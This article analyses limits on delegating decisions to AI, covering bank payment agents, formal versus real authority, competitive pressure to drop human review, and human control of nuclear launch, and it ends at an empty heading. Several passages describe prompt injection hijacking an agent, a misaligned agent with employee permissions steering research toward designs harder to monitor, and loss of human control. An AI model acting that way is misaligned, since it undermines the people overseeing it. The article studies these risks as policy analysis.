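# Limits on Delegating Power to AI

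## Power given to AI and the rules that limit it

Delegating power to AI means giving an AI system the authority to decide or act on behalf of a person or institution. Limits on delegation are rules that restrict which decisions people may hand over, how much authority the AI gets, how long it keeps that authority, or what conditions apply. These rules are meant to prevent a loss of human control that happens with everyone's permission.

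A clear example would be an AI that, for its own ends, broke into the system banks use to settle large sums with one another and started sending money out. Parts of this have already happened. In November 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attacks were abusing trusted business workflows to trigger unauthorized payments, as The Hacker News reported in *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). A month earlier, officials in Seoul were investigating breaches of at least seven financial institutions, which exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to Smalley (2026) in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. In both countries, people used the AI as a tool.

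The bank could also install the AI itself, give it credentials and put it in charge of the day's payments. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, tested a simple version of this job. They asked a general-purpose OpenAI model to act as a bank's cash manager in a series of short scenarios. Without special training, the model followed much the same prudent practices as a human cash manager.

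An AI has granted power when people give it that power openly and within the rules, and seized power when it takes it without authorization, by deception, intrusion or force. Both kinds can allow the same actions, just as an employee with permission and a burglar without it can move the same money.

The bank's own AI breaks no rule because its permission covers the payments in advance. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes a digital mandate, signed by the account holder, that states the scope, the limits, the identity of the agent and the conditions under which it may pay. Any payment that fits the mandate then counts as authorized, even if no person asked for it or saw it. Under most payment regimes, however, each order is still expected to trace back to an instruction from the account holder or a legally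 recognized agent. Containment (isolation, monitoring and shutdown, meant to keep an AI inside its authorization) does not solve the problem, because defenses that look for break-ins will not detect a run of foolish payments that the mandate allows.

An attacker can gain the use of power that an organization, such as a bank, has granted to an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or database that the agent reads.

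### When delegation becomes a catastrophe

People routinely hand decisions to accountants, pilots and thermostats, and can take them back. Delegation becomes a catastrophe only when people lose both effective influence over the decisions that matter and any realistic means of regaining it. This definition follows *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which applies it to humanity's influence over the long-term course of civilization. The paper notes that such a catastrophe could happen while people stay alive and even prosperous, and that they could keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

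They distinguish the two losses with two quantities. One represents how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is the probability that people keep their influence or eventually regain it, given that some hazardous process is under way. Neither has an agreed unit of measurement, and both are meant as aids to thinking, but they are useful even for a single bank. If a bank's AI runs every payment but its staff could take over again tomorrow, the staff have little influence now but good prospects of regaining it. A bank where staff still sign everything looks safer on paper, but if it has let its last experienced cash manager go, its staff have poor prospects of keeping their influence or regaining it.

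A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, argue that AI companies could unknowingly enable this. The companies cannot guarantee that their agents are aligned, and the tests meant to tell misaligned agents from aligned ones increasingly fail to do so. A company may therefore give a misaligned agent an employee's permissions. The agent can then do harm through decisions it is authorized to make, without breaking into any system. For instance, it could steer research toward designs that people will find harder to monitor.

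The other route does not require a misaligned AI, and the cash-management experiment contains a small example of it. Aldasoro and Desai told the model that it had $10 to spend, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment in the next period. It held back both small payments in all ten runs. It kept doing so in every run as they lowered the chance of the urgent payment from 50% to 0.5%, and wavered only below that. This is prudent for one bank, if inflexible. But banks rely on each other's payments for cash, so if every bank ran a similar agent, each would wait for money that the others were holding back, and payments could stall across the system. The experiment did not test this, since it involved a single agent weighing only its own costs, but Aldasoro and Desai list synchronized behavior among similar systems as a risk.

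Today, such a jam would be costly but recoverable, because a central bank can lend and staff can release payments by hand. It stops being recoverable when nobody remembers how to do this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an essay on the harm that incremental AI adoption could do, applies the same reasoning to governments. It describes people dropping out of government step by step, as systems route around human input because it causes errors or delay, or as explicit policy removes humans from critical processes. Each step can be sensible on its own, so it is hard to say which one somebody should have refused.

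Researchers have studied the power people give to AI less than AI's attempts to undermine human control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the second problem "active" loss of control, and most of the research concerns it. Loss of control is "passive" when important decisions go to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or when people stop overseeing them out of trust. The 2026 edition covers passive loss of control in a footnote to its section on loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025. They found loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but comes largely from artificial settings. They did not cover passive and delegated routes, so there is no comparable grading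 of the evidence on granted power. Much of what can be learned about it comes from institutions that have already handed decisions to machines.

### Four kinds of limit

Delegation limits come in four kinds. The bank and its AI can illustrate each, with invented figures:

- Required human decisions: the AI may prepare any payment, but a person must approve each one above $10 million.
- Caps: the AI may send no more than $50 million a day on its own.
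- Sunset and review: the AI's mandate lapses after six months unless the board examines its record and renews it.
- Rules preserving human capacity: staff run the payment desk without the AI one day a month, so that they can still take over.

Davidovic and Tourpe propose approval thresholds and manual overrides for payment agents, and describe digital wallets that enforce spending limits automatically. Some institutions go further and declare a decision non-delegable, which commits them to having humans make it however capable their AI becomes.

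Required decisions and caps protect the influence people have now, while sunset clauses (provisions that end a permission on a set date unless someone renews it) and training protect people's ability to take back the power they delegated. The limits also depend on one another. A board can refuse to renew the AI's mandate only if someone else can do the job when it ends. Aldasoro and Desai list the erosion of staff skills among the risks of automated cash management. If a bank ignored that risk, its sunset clause would become a formality even though no one had voted to weaken it.

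A human is in the loop when an action cannot proceed until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, because they are asleep, overworked or unsure, a payment waits under the first arrangement and goes out under the second.

Aldasoro and Desai set out five levels of autonomy for payment agents, and the boundary between advising and acting falls between the second and third. At the first, the AI issues simple alerts and the cash manager makes every decision. At the second, it recommends actions and the manager carries them out. At the third, it executes predefined routines, such as routing non-urgent payments, with no human trigger. At the fourth, it adapts its strategy in real time within risk limits that the manager sets, which amounts to a cap with a human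 on the loop. At the fifth, it runs the whole process with minimal oversight.

Keeping a human in the loop can make payments less safe. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that holding a payment for approval can create a shortage of cash elsewhere, and they doubt that human approval is enough when failures come fast or in clusters. If the person instead monitors payments and steps in only when needed (on the loop), the delay disappears. But large payments become legally final once they settle, so a supervisor who notices a mistake a minute later may be unable to reverse it. Supervision on the loop offers little protection unless an action is slow enough to stop or can be undone.

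### Who decides when a person approves

An approval rule determines who must sign off on a decision, but not whose judgment produces it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard analysis of this gap, distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. In its opening example, a company's shareholders have limited control over the board, and top executives may dominate the board. Those executives often rubber-stamp the projects of the divisions below them, approving them without forming their own judgment.

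In their model a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior learns enough to judge with probability p, and the subordinate with probability q. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favorite project, worth B to her. If she is not, and the subordinate is, she accepts his favorite, which is worth only a fraction α of B to her on average. In slightly simplified notation, her expected gain is

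p·B + (1 − p)·q·α·B − the cost of investigating.

An uninformed superior does best to approve her subordinate's proposal, because picking an option blindly could leave her with something much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

The subordinate could be an AI working under a bank officer who must approve 400 payment decisions a day and has time to examine 20 of them, so p is 0.05. If the AI is always informed, q is 1. The officer signs all 400 decisions, but the AI makes 95% of them. If the AI's aims closely match the bank's, with α at 0.95, the bank gets about 95% of the best possible result, and the arrangement looks like a success. If α falls to 0.5, the bank gets about 53%, although the officer's day looks the same.

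The analogy understates the problem, because Aghion and Tirole treat α as known and generally assume that the subordinate's favorite project does the superior at least some good. Neither assumption is safe with a misaligned AI. If its proposals can do serious harm, blind approval is no longer sensible, but an officer who checks one proposal in twenty may be slow to realize this. Their argument about information applies well to AI, but it is doubtful that software, like a human subordinate, would make less effort if it expected to be overruled.

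Aghion and Tirole name conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgency and too many superiors sharing oversight. An AI that works fast and produces a lot creates the first two. Pistillo and colleagues see this in AI companies, where the volume and speed of AI output push reviewers to either rubber-stamp it or hand the review to more AI agents.

Influence over a decision can come from choosing the options as well as from knowing about them. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the same theory to AI advice and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Some of that authority may belong to the system's developer. Park compared a Meta model before and after alignment training, the stage at which a developer shapes a model's values, on 20 business decisions.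 After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. A bank that buys its AI from a vendor therefore takes on some of the vendor's priorities, and better instructions to the system may not remove them.

Requiring an officer to approve an AI's proposals protects the officer's formal authority, but their real authority still depends on their workload, time and access to independent information. Limiting how many proposals the AI may submit each day might help the officer's judgment more than requiring a second signature would.

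### What to ask of a limit

Any limit on delegating power to AI is easier to judge if we know exactly what it restricts, who enforces it, what a rival would gain by breaking it, and what happened once people had a reason to break it.

The first two questions have fairly clear answers for payment agents. The limit restricts the size and type of payment. In the design that Davidovic and Tourpe favor, a separate layer of fixed rules sits between the AI and the settlement system and rejects any payment outside the mandate, however good the AI's reasons. This is harder to bypass than an office policy that a manager can waive, although the bank that writes the mandate can also widen it. A bank that dropped the approval step could settle faster than its rivals and employ fewer people to check payments, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that competition can lead companies and governments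 to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. The last question has no good answer in payments yet, because the use of such agents was still at an early stage as of April 2026. Stock exchanges, power grids, cockpits and nuclear forces have longer records because they have used automation for decades.

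## Why competitors hand over decisions

Once one bank gains an edge by dropping human approval of payments, its rivals' managers will want to drop it too, even if they would have preferred that every bank keep it. Companies, governments and armies can all face this kind of pressure.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this pressure could end in catastrophe. According to the paper, economies and states serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees this. People keep these institutions in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the institutions also need people's work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate them and avoid enraging them, and a soldier can refuse an outrageous order. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers,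 and companies have to please their customers.

AI that does the same work more cheaply removes a state's need for its citizens' work. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies loses little when its citizens are poor or angry, and a state with automated police does not depend on officers' willingness to obey. Elections could continue, but they would decide less if politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The closest parallel today is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can be less accountable to its citizens.

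The damage can then spread from one institution to another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby governments and sway public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports everyone who loses work to AI, those people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the economy, the state and culture all drift in the same direction, people could end up unable to control resources or influence events, even if every AI system did what its operators asked.

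The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that a state will stop serving its citizens once it no longer needs them. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' money. But Norway still taxes its citizens and relies on their work, so its example tests only part of the claim. No state has managed without its people's labor, so there is no direct evidence of how one would behave.

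*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes several limits. Regulators could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems' autonomy in particular domains, their ownership of assets, or their participation in markets. Governments could tax AI revenue progressively and use some of the money to keep people working in key sectors. *Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised.

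It nevertheless expects such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If only some countries accept the sacrifice, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence.

Delegation can also make further delegation harder to refuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a cycle in which AI first writes emails and handles paperwork, then supervises departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid.

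This is a scenario, and the paper gives no data on how fast such dependence builds. Its own recommendations illustrate how people who see the danger clearly may still conclude that they have to keep up. It advises states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to integrate AI carefully into military command, because a force without the technology would be outmatched.

### Two firms and a fine

An example with invented payoffs shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two competing firms each decide whether to keep human review of their AI's decisions. If both keep it, each earns 3. If only one drops it, that firm is faster and cheaper and earns 4, while the other loses business and earns 1. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, both make more costly mistakes, and each earns 2.

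If a firm's rival keeps review, the firm earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Dropping review is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it earns more whatever the rival does. Both firms drop it and earn 2, although each would earn 3 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep review does not solve it, because each firm earns 1 more by breaking the promise.

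A rule with a fine attached can solve it, if the fine is large enough. The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the fine. Since dropping review gains a firm 1, the rule changes its choice only if

chance of detection × fine > 1.

If inspectors catch 20% of violations, the fine has to exceed 5. That is more than the firm earns even in its best case, so it might be unable to pay. If they catch half, a fine just above 2 is enough. Better inspection may therefore be more useful than a heavier fine, but it is difficult because a firm can keep its reviewers on the payroll and have them sign whatever the AI proposes.

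The two firms might restrain each other without a regulator if they compete year after year and each can see what the other is doing. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that breaks this arrangement gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. Restraint then pays as long as the firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. Two patient firms could easily meet that condition, but restraint would be much harder to sustain among hundreds of firms that cannot see whether the others have kept review.

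### Why review gets more expensive as AI gets faster

The gain from dropping review will probably not stay at 1. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to describe machines that split work among many processors, explains why. If one step takes a fraction r of the original time and cannot go faster, and everything else becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

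1 / (r + (1 − r)/s).

If human review takes a fraction r of the original time, the speed-up of the whole process cannot exceed 1/r while the review stays, however fast the other steps become. For example, if review takes 10% of the original time, the process can never become more than ten times as fast.

Take a job that used to need 100 hours, 10 of them for review:

| Speed of the other work | Hours with review | Overall speed-up with review | Hours without review | How much faster the job gets if review goes |
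|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 1 | 90 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 19 | 5.3 | 9 | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12 times |

The review takes 10 hours in every row. In the first row, dropping it would save only a tenth of the time. By the last row, it takes up more than 90% of the job, and a rival that skips it finishes in under an hour.

The fine must also grow with the gain from dropping review. If the chance of detection is 20%, a gain of 1 requires a fine above 5, and a gain of 3 requires a fine above 15. A penalty that works when lawmakers set it can therefore become too small as AI improves, even if nobody weakens the law.

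Amdahl's law does not make the loss of human review inevitable. Reviewers can use better tools or check only a sample of decisions, although both may reduce how much they really decide. A firm can also hire more reviewers and process many jobs at once, producing more even though each job still waits 10 hours. The delay also matters only where speed is valuable. A pension fund choosing investments for the next thirty years gains little by choosing them in seconds, whereas a trading firm may lose a deal to whoever acts first.

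### The AI layoff trap

Restraint is harder with more than two firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of identical firms that each choose what share of their workers' tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm money and eliminates one worker's job. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's products, while owners spend none of theirs. Laid-off workers replace only part of their lost wages, so each layoff reduces the industry's sales. The firms split the industry's revenue equally, so the firm that lays off a worker bears only a small share of the loss.

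With the paper's illustrative values, a task costs $100 when a worker does it and $30 when AI does, so automating it saves $70. The laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost wages and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. Seven firms share that loss equally, so the one that automates loses only $5.

Each firm keeps automating until the growing difficulty of fitting AI into its work cancels out the gain. With these values, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, whereas 35% would maximize the firms' combined profit. Both workers and owners end up worse off than if the firms had automated less.

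Firms may all foresee this and still be unable to stop it, because each earns more by automating more, whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give further reasons why a voluntary agreement would fail. Firms cannot easily observe how much their rivals have automated. The harm from any one firm is too small to be worth negotiating over. Automation is also hard to reverse, so retaliating later does not undo a breach. If only some firms sign, even they automate too much, because they ignore the harm to everyone outside the agreement.

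In the model, industries with many competitors and the most capable AI are hit hardest. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales, so it would not automate too much. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because each firm automates further to win customers from the others, and these gains cancel out when they all do it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for the effect in customer support, software services and the back offices of financial institutions.

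Only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. In the example, the tax would be $30, the part of the $35 loss that falls on the other six firms. Retraining helps to the extent that it restores workers' incomes, and sharing profits with workers also helps somewhat. A universal basic income would support people who lose their jobs, but like a tax on profits, it doesn't change a firm's reason to automate. If only one country taxed automation, the automation might move abroad.

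All of this assumes that laid-off workers lose income overall. If most of them moved into better-paid jobs, competing firms would automate too little rather than too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely in the near term, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

The model is about layoffs, which are different from handing over decisions. A firm can automate its data entry without giving AI any authority, or let AI choose its investments without laying anyone off. The AI in the model also never makes a harmful decision. But the effect of sharing a loss applies to handing over decisions too. If banks' payment agents together caused a payments jam, each bank would have kept all the money it saved on staff and borne only part of the damage.

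The comparison works less well when a firm pays for its own mistakes. A company whose AI pays the wrong supplier loses its own money, so it has good reason to check the AI's work. The model's reassuring result about monopolists is also less convincing for delegation, because a monopolist bears its own lost sales but may not bear the harm its AI does to outsiders. A tax on delegated decisions would also be hard to collect, because payroll records show layoffs but not whether an AI now makes the decisions that an employee still signs.

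### What can make restraint pay

In the two-firm example, dropping review was the better choice only because of the payoffs, which liability and insurance can change. Suppose dropping review adds a 10% chance each year of an accident for which a court would make the firm pay 15. The expected cost is 1.5, more than the gain of 1, so the firm keeps its reviewers. An insurer would have the same effect if it raised the firm's premium by 1.5 for dropping review, and managers might take a yearly bill they are sure to get more seriously than an unlikely lawsuit. The insurer also has its own reasons to check that the review is real.

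Customers can also lead firms to keep human review, if they will pay more for decisions that a person has examined and can tell which firms provide them. Review may also pay for itself while AI still makes frequent, expensive mistakes, but this reason is likely to fade. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that getting people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

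Liability works best when a victim can show who caused the harm and the firm can afford to pay. It works better for a wrongly refused loan than for the slow loss of a profession's skills, for which no particular person can sue. It also does little about a disaster that would cost more than the firm is worth. In aviation and other dangerous industries, liability works alongside mandatory standards, enforcement and a public that tolerates little risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes comparable arrangements for AI as new or missing.

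The most direct solution is a rule that binds every competitor. In the two-firm example, an enforced requirement to keep review raises each firm's earnings from 2 to 3. A firm could therefore sincerely lobby for a rule that it would break if it could do so without penalty.

The difficulty is making a rule cover all the rivals. A national regulator can inspect every bank in the country, but no regulator has that power over armies. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty to pause dangerous AI development "toothless" unless compliance can be verified, because each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret and would therefore continue too. Such a treaty would have to cover research that is easy to hide, so a rule about a few visible decisions might be easier to check.

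### What experts expect

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. One risk was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI as well as AI decisions that reduce human control. It also includes people feeling disempowered or losing mental abilities, so it is broader than granted power. Participants rated only risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

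They considered the five years to 2030 under two scenarios. In one, organizations and governments carry on as they are. In the other, they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy.

On average, the panel estimated a probability of between 5% and 10% that loss of human agency would cause a catastrophe with mitigation. The panel expected more severe harm without mitigation, but loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks, with an average severity of at most 3.44 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Mitigation lowered the average severity of each risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, so the panel expected moderate efforts to help only somewhat.

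The panel was more hopeful about competition itself. It put the chance of a catastrophe from "competitive dynamics", meaning AI developers or states racing one another, at 16.6% without mitigation and 7% with it. This was one of the largest drops in the study. Experts may think races are easier to restrain than other risks, or the drop may be large only because the initial estimate was higher.

These numbers are informed opinions, and they may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. On the other hand, Saeri and colleagues note that their severity scale may suit security threats better than gradual social change. A five-year horizon also leaves out most of the slow process that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

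Some participants explained their ratings in written comments, which do not represent the panel as a whole. One put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% without mitigation and 5% with it, reasoning that cheap, practical controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another, writing about overreliance on AI, predicted that firms buying AI models would ignore even effective safeguards because they have incentives to. A third expected people to neglect loss of agency over the next five years, which might be the best time to prevent its worst forms.

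## Nuclear launch: decisions reserved for people

The United States, Britain, France and China, four of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, have promised to keep the decision to launch them under human control, even though no regulator can fine them for letting a machine decide. Nuclear launch is therefore the clearest case of a non-delegable decision, and rival states have accepted much the same limit on it.

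### From warning to launch

In the United States, satellites first detect the heat of a missile's engines, and radars then track the missile. Officers at warning centers judge whether the signals show a real attack. If they think so, senior commanders brief the president, who can choose a prepared attack plan or wait. If the president chooses to attack, a coded order goes to the crews, who check the code and launch. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. The president may have only minutes to decide after hearing of an attack.

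AI could enter at every step:

| Step | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch | Filter out false tracks and spot faulty sensors |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Combine intelligence and compare the signal with past launches |
| Options | Commanders brief the president | Propose targets and compare responses |
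| Decision | The president decides whether to launch | Decide in the president's place |
| Execution | Crews receive the order and launch | Protect the network from hackers, or launch without a crew |

Early-warning systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically, while human operators interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024, the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that judges how likely an object is to be a missile from how fast and how high it flies and what shape it has. But *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The department has concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work.

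More accurate warning systems would make an accidental war less likely. But false alarms would probably still outnumber attacks, because attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and that the system raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Even if it never misses an attack, about 99% of its alarms are false. If AI cuts false alarms to 1 day in 10,000, about 91% of alarms are still false. But the officers on duty would see an alarm about once every 25 years instead of once every three, and might be more inclined to believe it.

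Developers also have little to train such a system on. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that there is, thankfully, no extensive real-world data on nuclear war.

### The Petrov incident

The standard argument for keeping a person in the launch process draws on an incident on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a computer error, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than the handful of missiles on his screen. He did not report an attack to his superiors, and no missiles came. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a report from him could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation. The leaders might also have waited.

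Unlike the warning system, Petrov had an idea of what an American attack would look like. Agahi argues that AI may similarly be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a genuine threat.

But Petrov had no authority to launch anything. He worked at the assessment step, two steps before the decision. His story therefore supports keeping human judgment in early warning. A rule that reserves only the launch decision for people would allow a government to replace officers like him with AI.

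### What governments have promised

The commitments of 2022 covered more than the launch itself. In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence. Britain's policy on military AI, published in June, promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. That summer, a paper by the United States, Britain and France for the conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used almost the same words as the American review.

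The US–China statement of November 2024 was narrower. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define control or say how either side would verify it. Scharre and Depp nevertheless call China's public agreement a "valuable first step".

A month later, the United States put the principle into law. Section 1638 of its defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets military policy, makes it national policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The section sets no penalty for violating this policy. It permits AI in early warning and strategic communications and keeps final authorization with people, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for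 Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the fiscal 2027 act would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The draft omits a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days before the committee finished, so AI could still recommend targets as long as a person decided to launch.

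The ban was not yet law in early December 2026. On July 14, the Senate voted 50–46 to open debate on the defense bill, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month, 216–212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In December, lawmakers were still weighing what to put in the bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026). The two chambers had yet to agree on a single text, and they could drop the ban.

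### Why this limit attracts agreement

A launch decision is easy to define because it is a single order, given by either a person or a machine. A bank that promises human review of its payments, by contrast, has to decide which payments to review and how careful the review must be.

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is also extremely rare, so keeping a person in charge of it has almost no day-to-day drawback. A government gains nothing on an ordinary day by automating that decision, whereas a bank saves money every working day by dropping human review.

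Leaders also have their own reasons to keep this power. Few presidents would willingly give up so much authority. A machine could launch by mistake and get the country that built it destroyed, and an enemy might hack it. A government therefore has good reason to keep the promise whatever its rivals do, unlike the two competing firms, which each earned more by dropping review. Researchers who favor more AI in nuclear forces tend to agree. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see benefits for AI in many parts of nuclear deterrence but insist that people must decide whether to use the weapons.

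The Soviet Union came closest to handing the launch of nuclear weapons to a machine with a Cold War system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which was designed for the case in which every leader was dead. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who still had to take the last step.

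The limit is harder to keep when a government fears it will have no time to decide. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system because hypersonic and stealthy missiles give so little warning. This argument is weak for a country with missile submarines at sea, since they can survive a first strike and retaliate hours later. It is stronger for a country whose weapons an enemy could destroy all at once.

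### Threats that nobody can call off

A government might also automate its launch decision to win a confrontation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider a scenario in which Russia invades a country such as Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because a leader who carried it out would risk the destruction of his own country in retaliation. A computer would launch anyway, unless its programmers had designed it to take the consequences into account.

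The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Automating a launch would work similarly, and would remove human choice more completely than issuing a public ultimatum or putting weapons on high alert.

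Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warned NATO in vague terms against using missiles or strike aircraft, then explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In some versions Putin would decide whether to launch, and in others AI would launch automatically once Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack.

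In the first experiment, in September 2023, about half of the 800 members of the public read each explicit version. In the second, in February 2024, about 1,060 people read milder wording, without the line saying a computer would make the final decision. In the third, in October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both explicit versions in random order.

The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the same threat with Putin in charge:

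| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

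In the first experiment, 20% of participants who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, so it had few visible drawbacks for the side making the threat.

The evidence that automation makes nuclear threats more credible is weaker for politicians, whose opinions matter most in a crisis. On average, members of Parliament put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat with Putin in charge, and 39.1% after the automated threat. Almost all of the increase came from making the threat explicit, which a leader can do without AI. Schwartz and Horowitz's 2026 summary of the study, that automated threats are more credible, is true of the public but not of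 the politicians.

The politicians were nevertheless less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

The scenario also made automation look easier to exploit than it would be, because in it British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemies that it had given up control, while having a strong reason to keep a secret way to stop the launch. If the enemy suspected such an override, the threat would lose much of its advantage. Without one, a false alarm could start the war that the government was hoping to avoid. Governments therefore have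 an incentive to automate, but automation would probably appeal mainly to a leader already willing to take extreme risks. Russia, the country in the scenario, is not among the four that Schwartz and Horowitz list as having made commitments to limit AI in nuclear command.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

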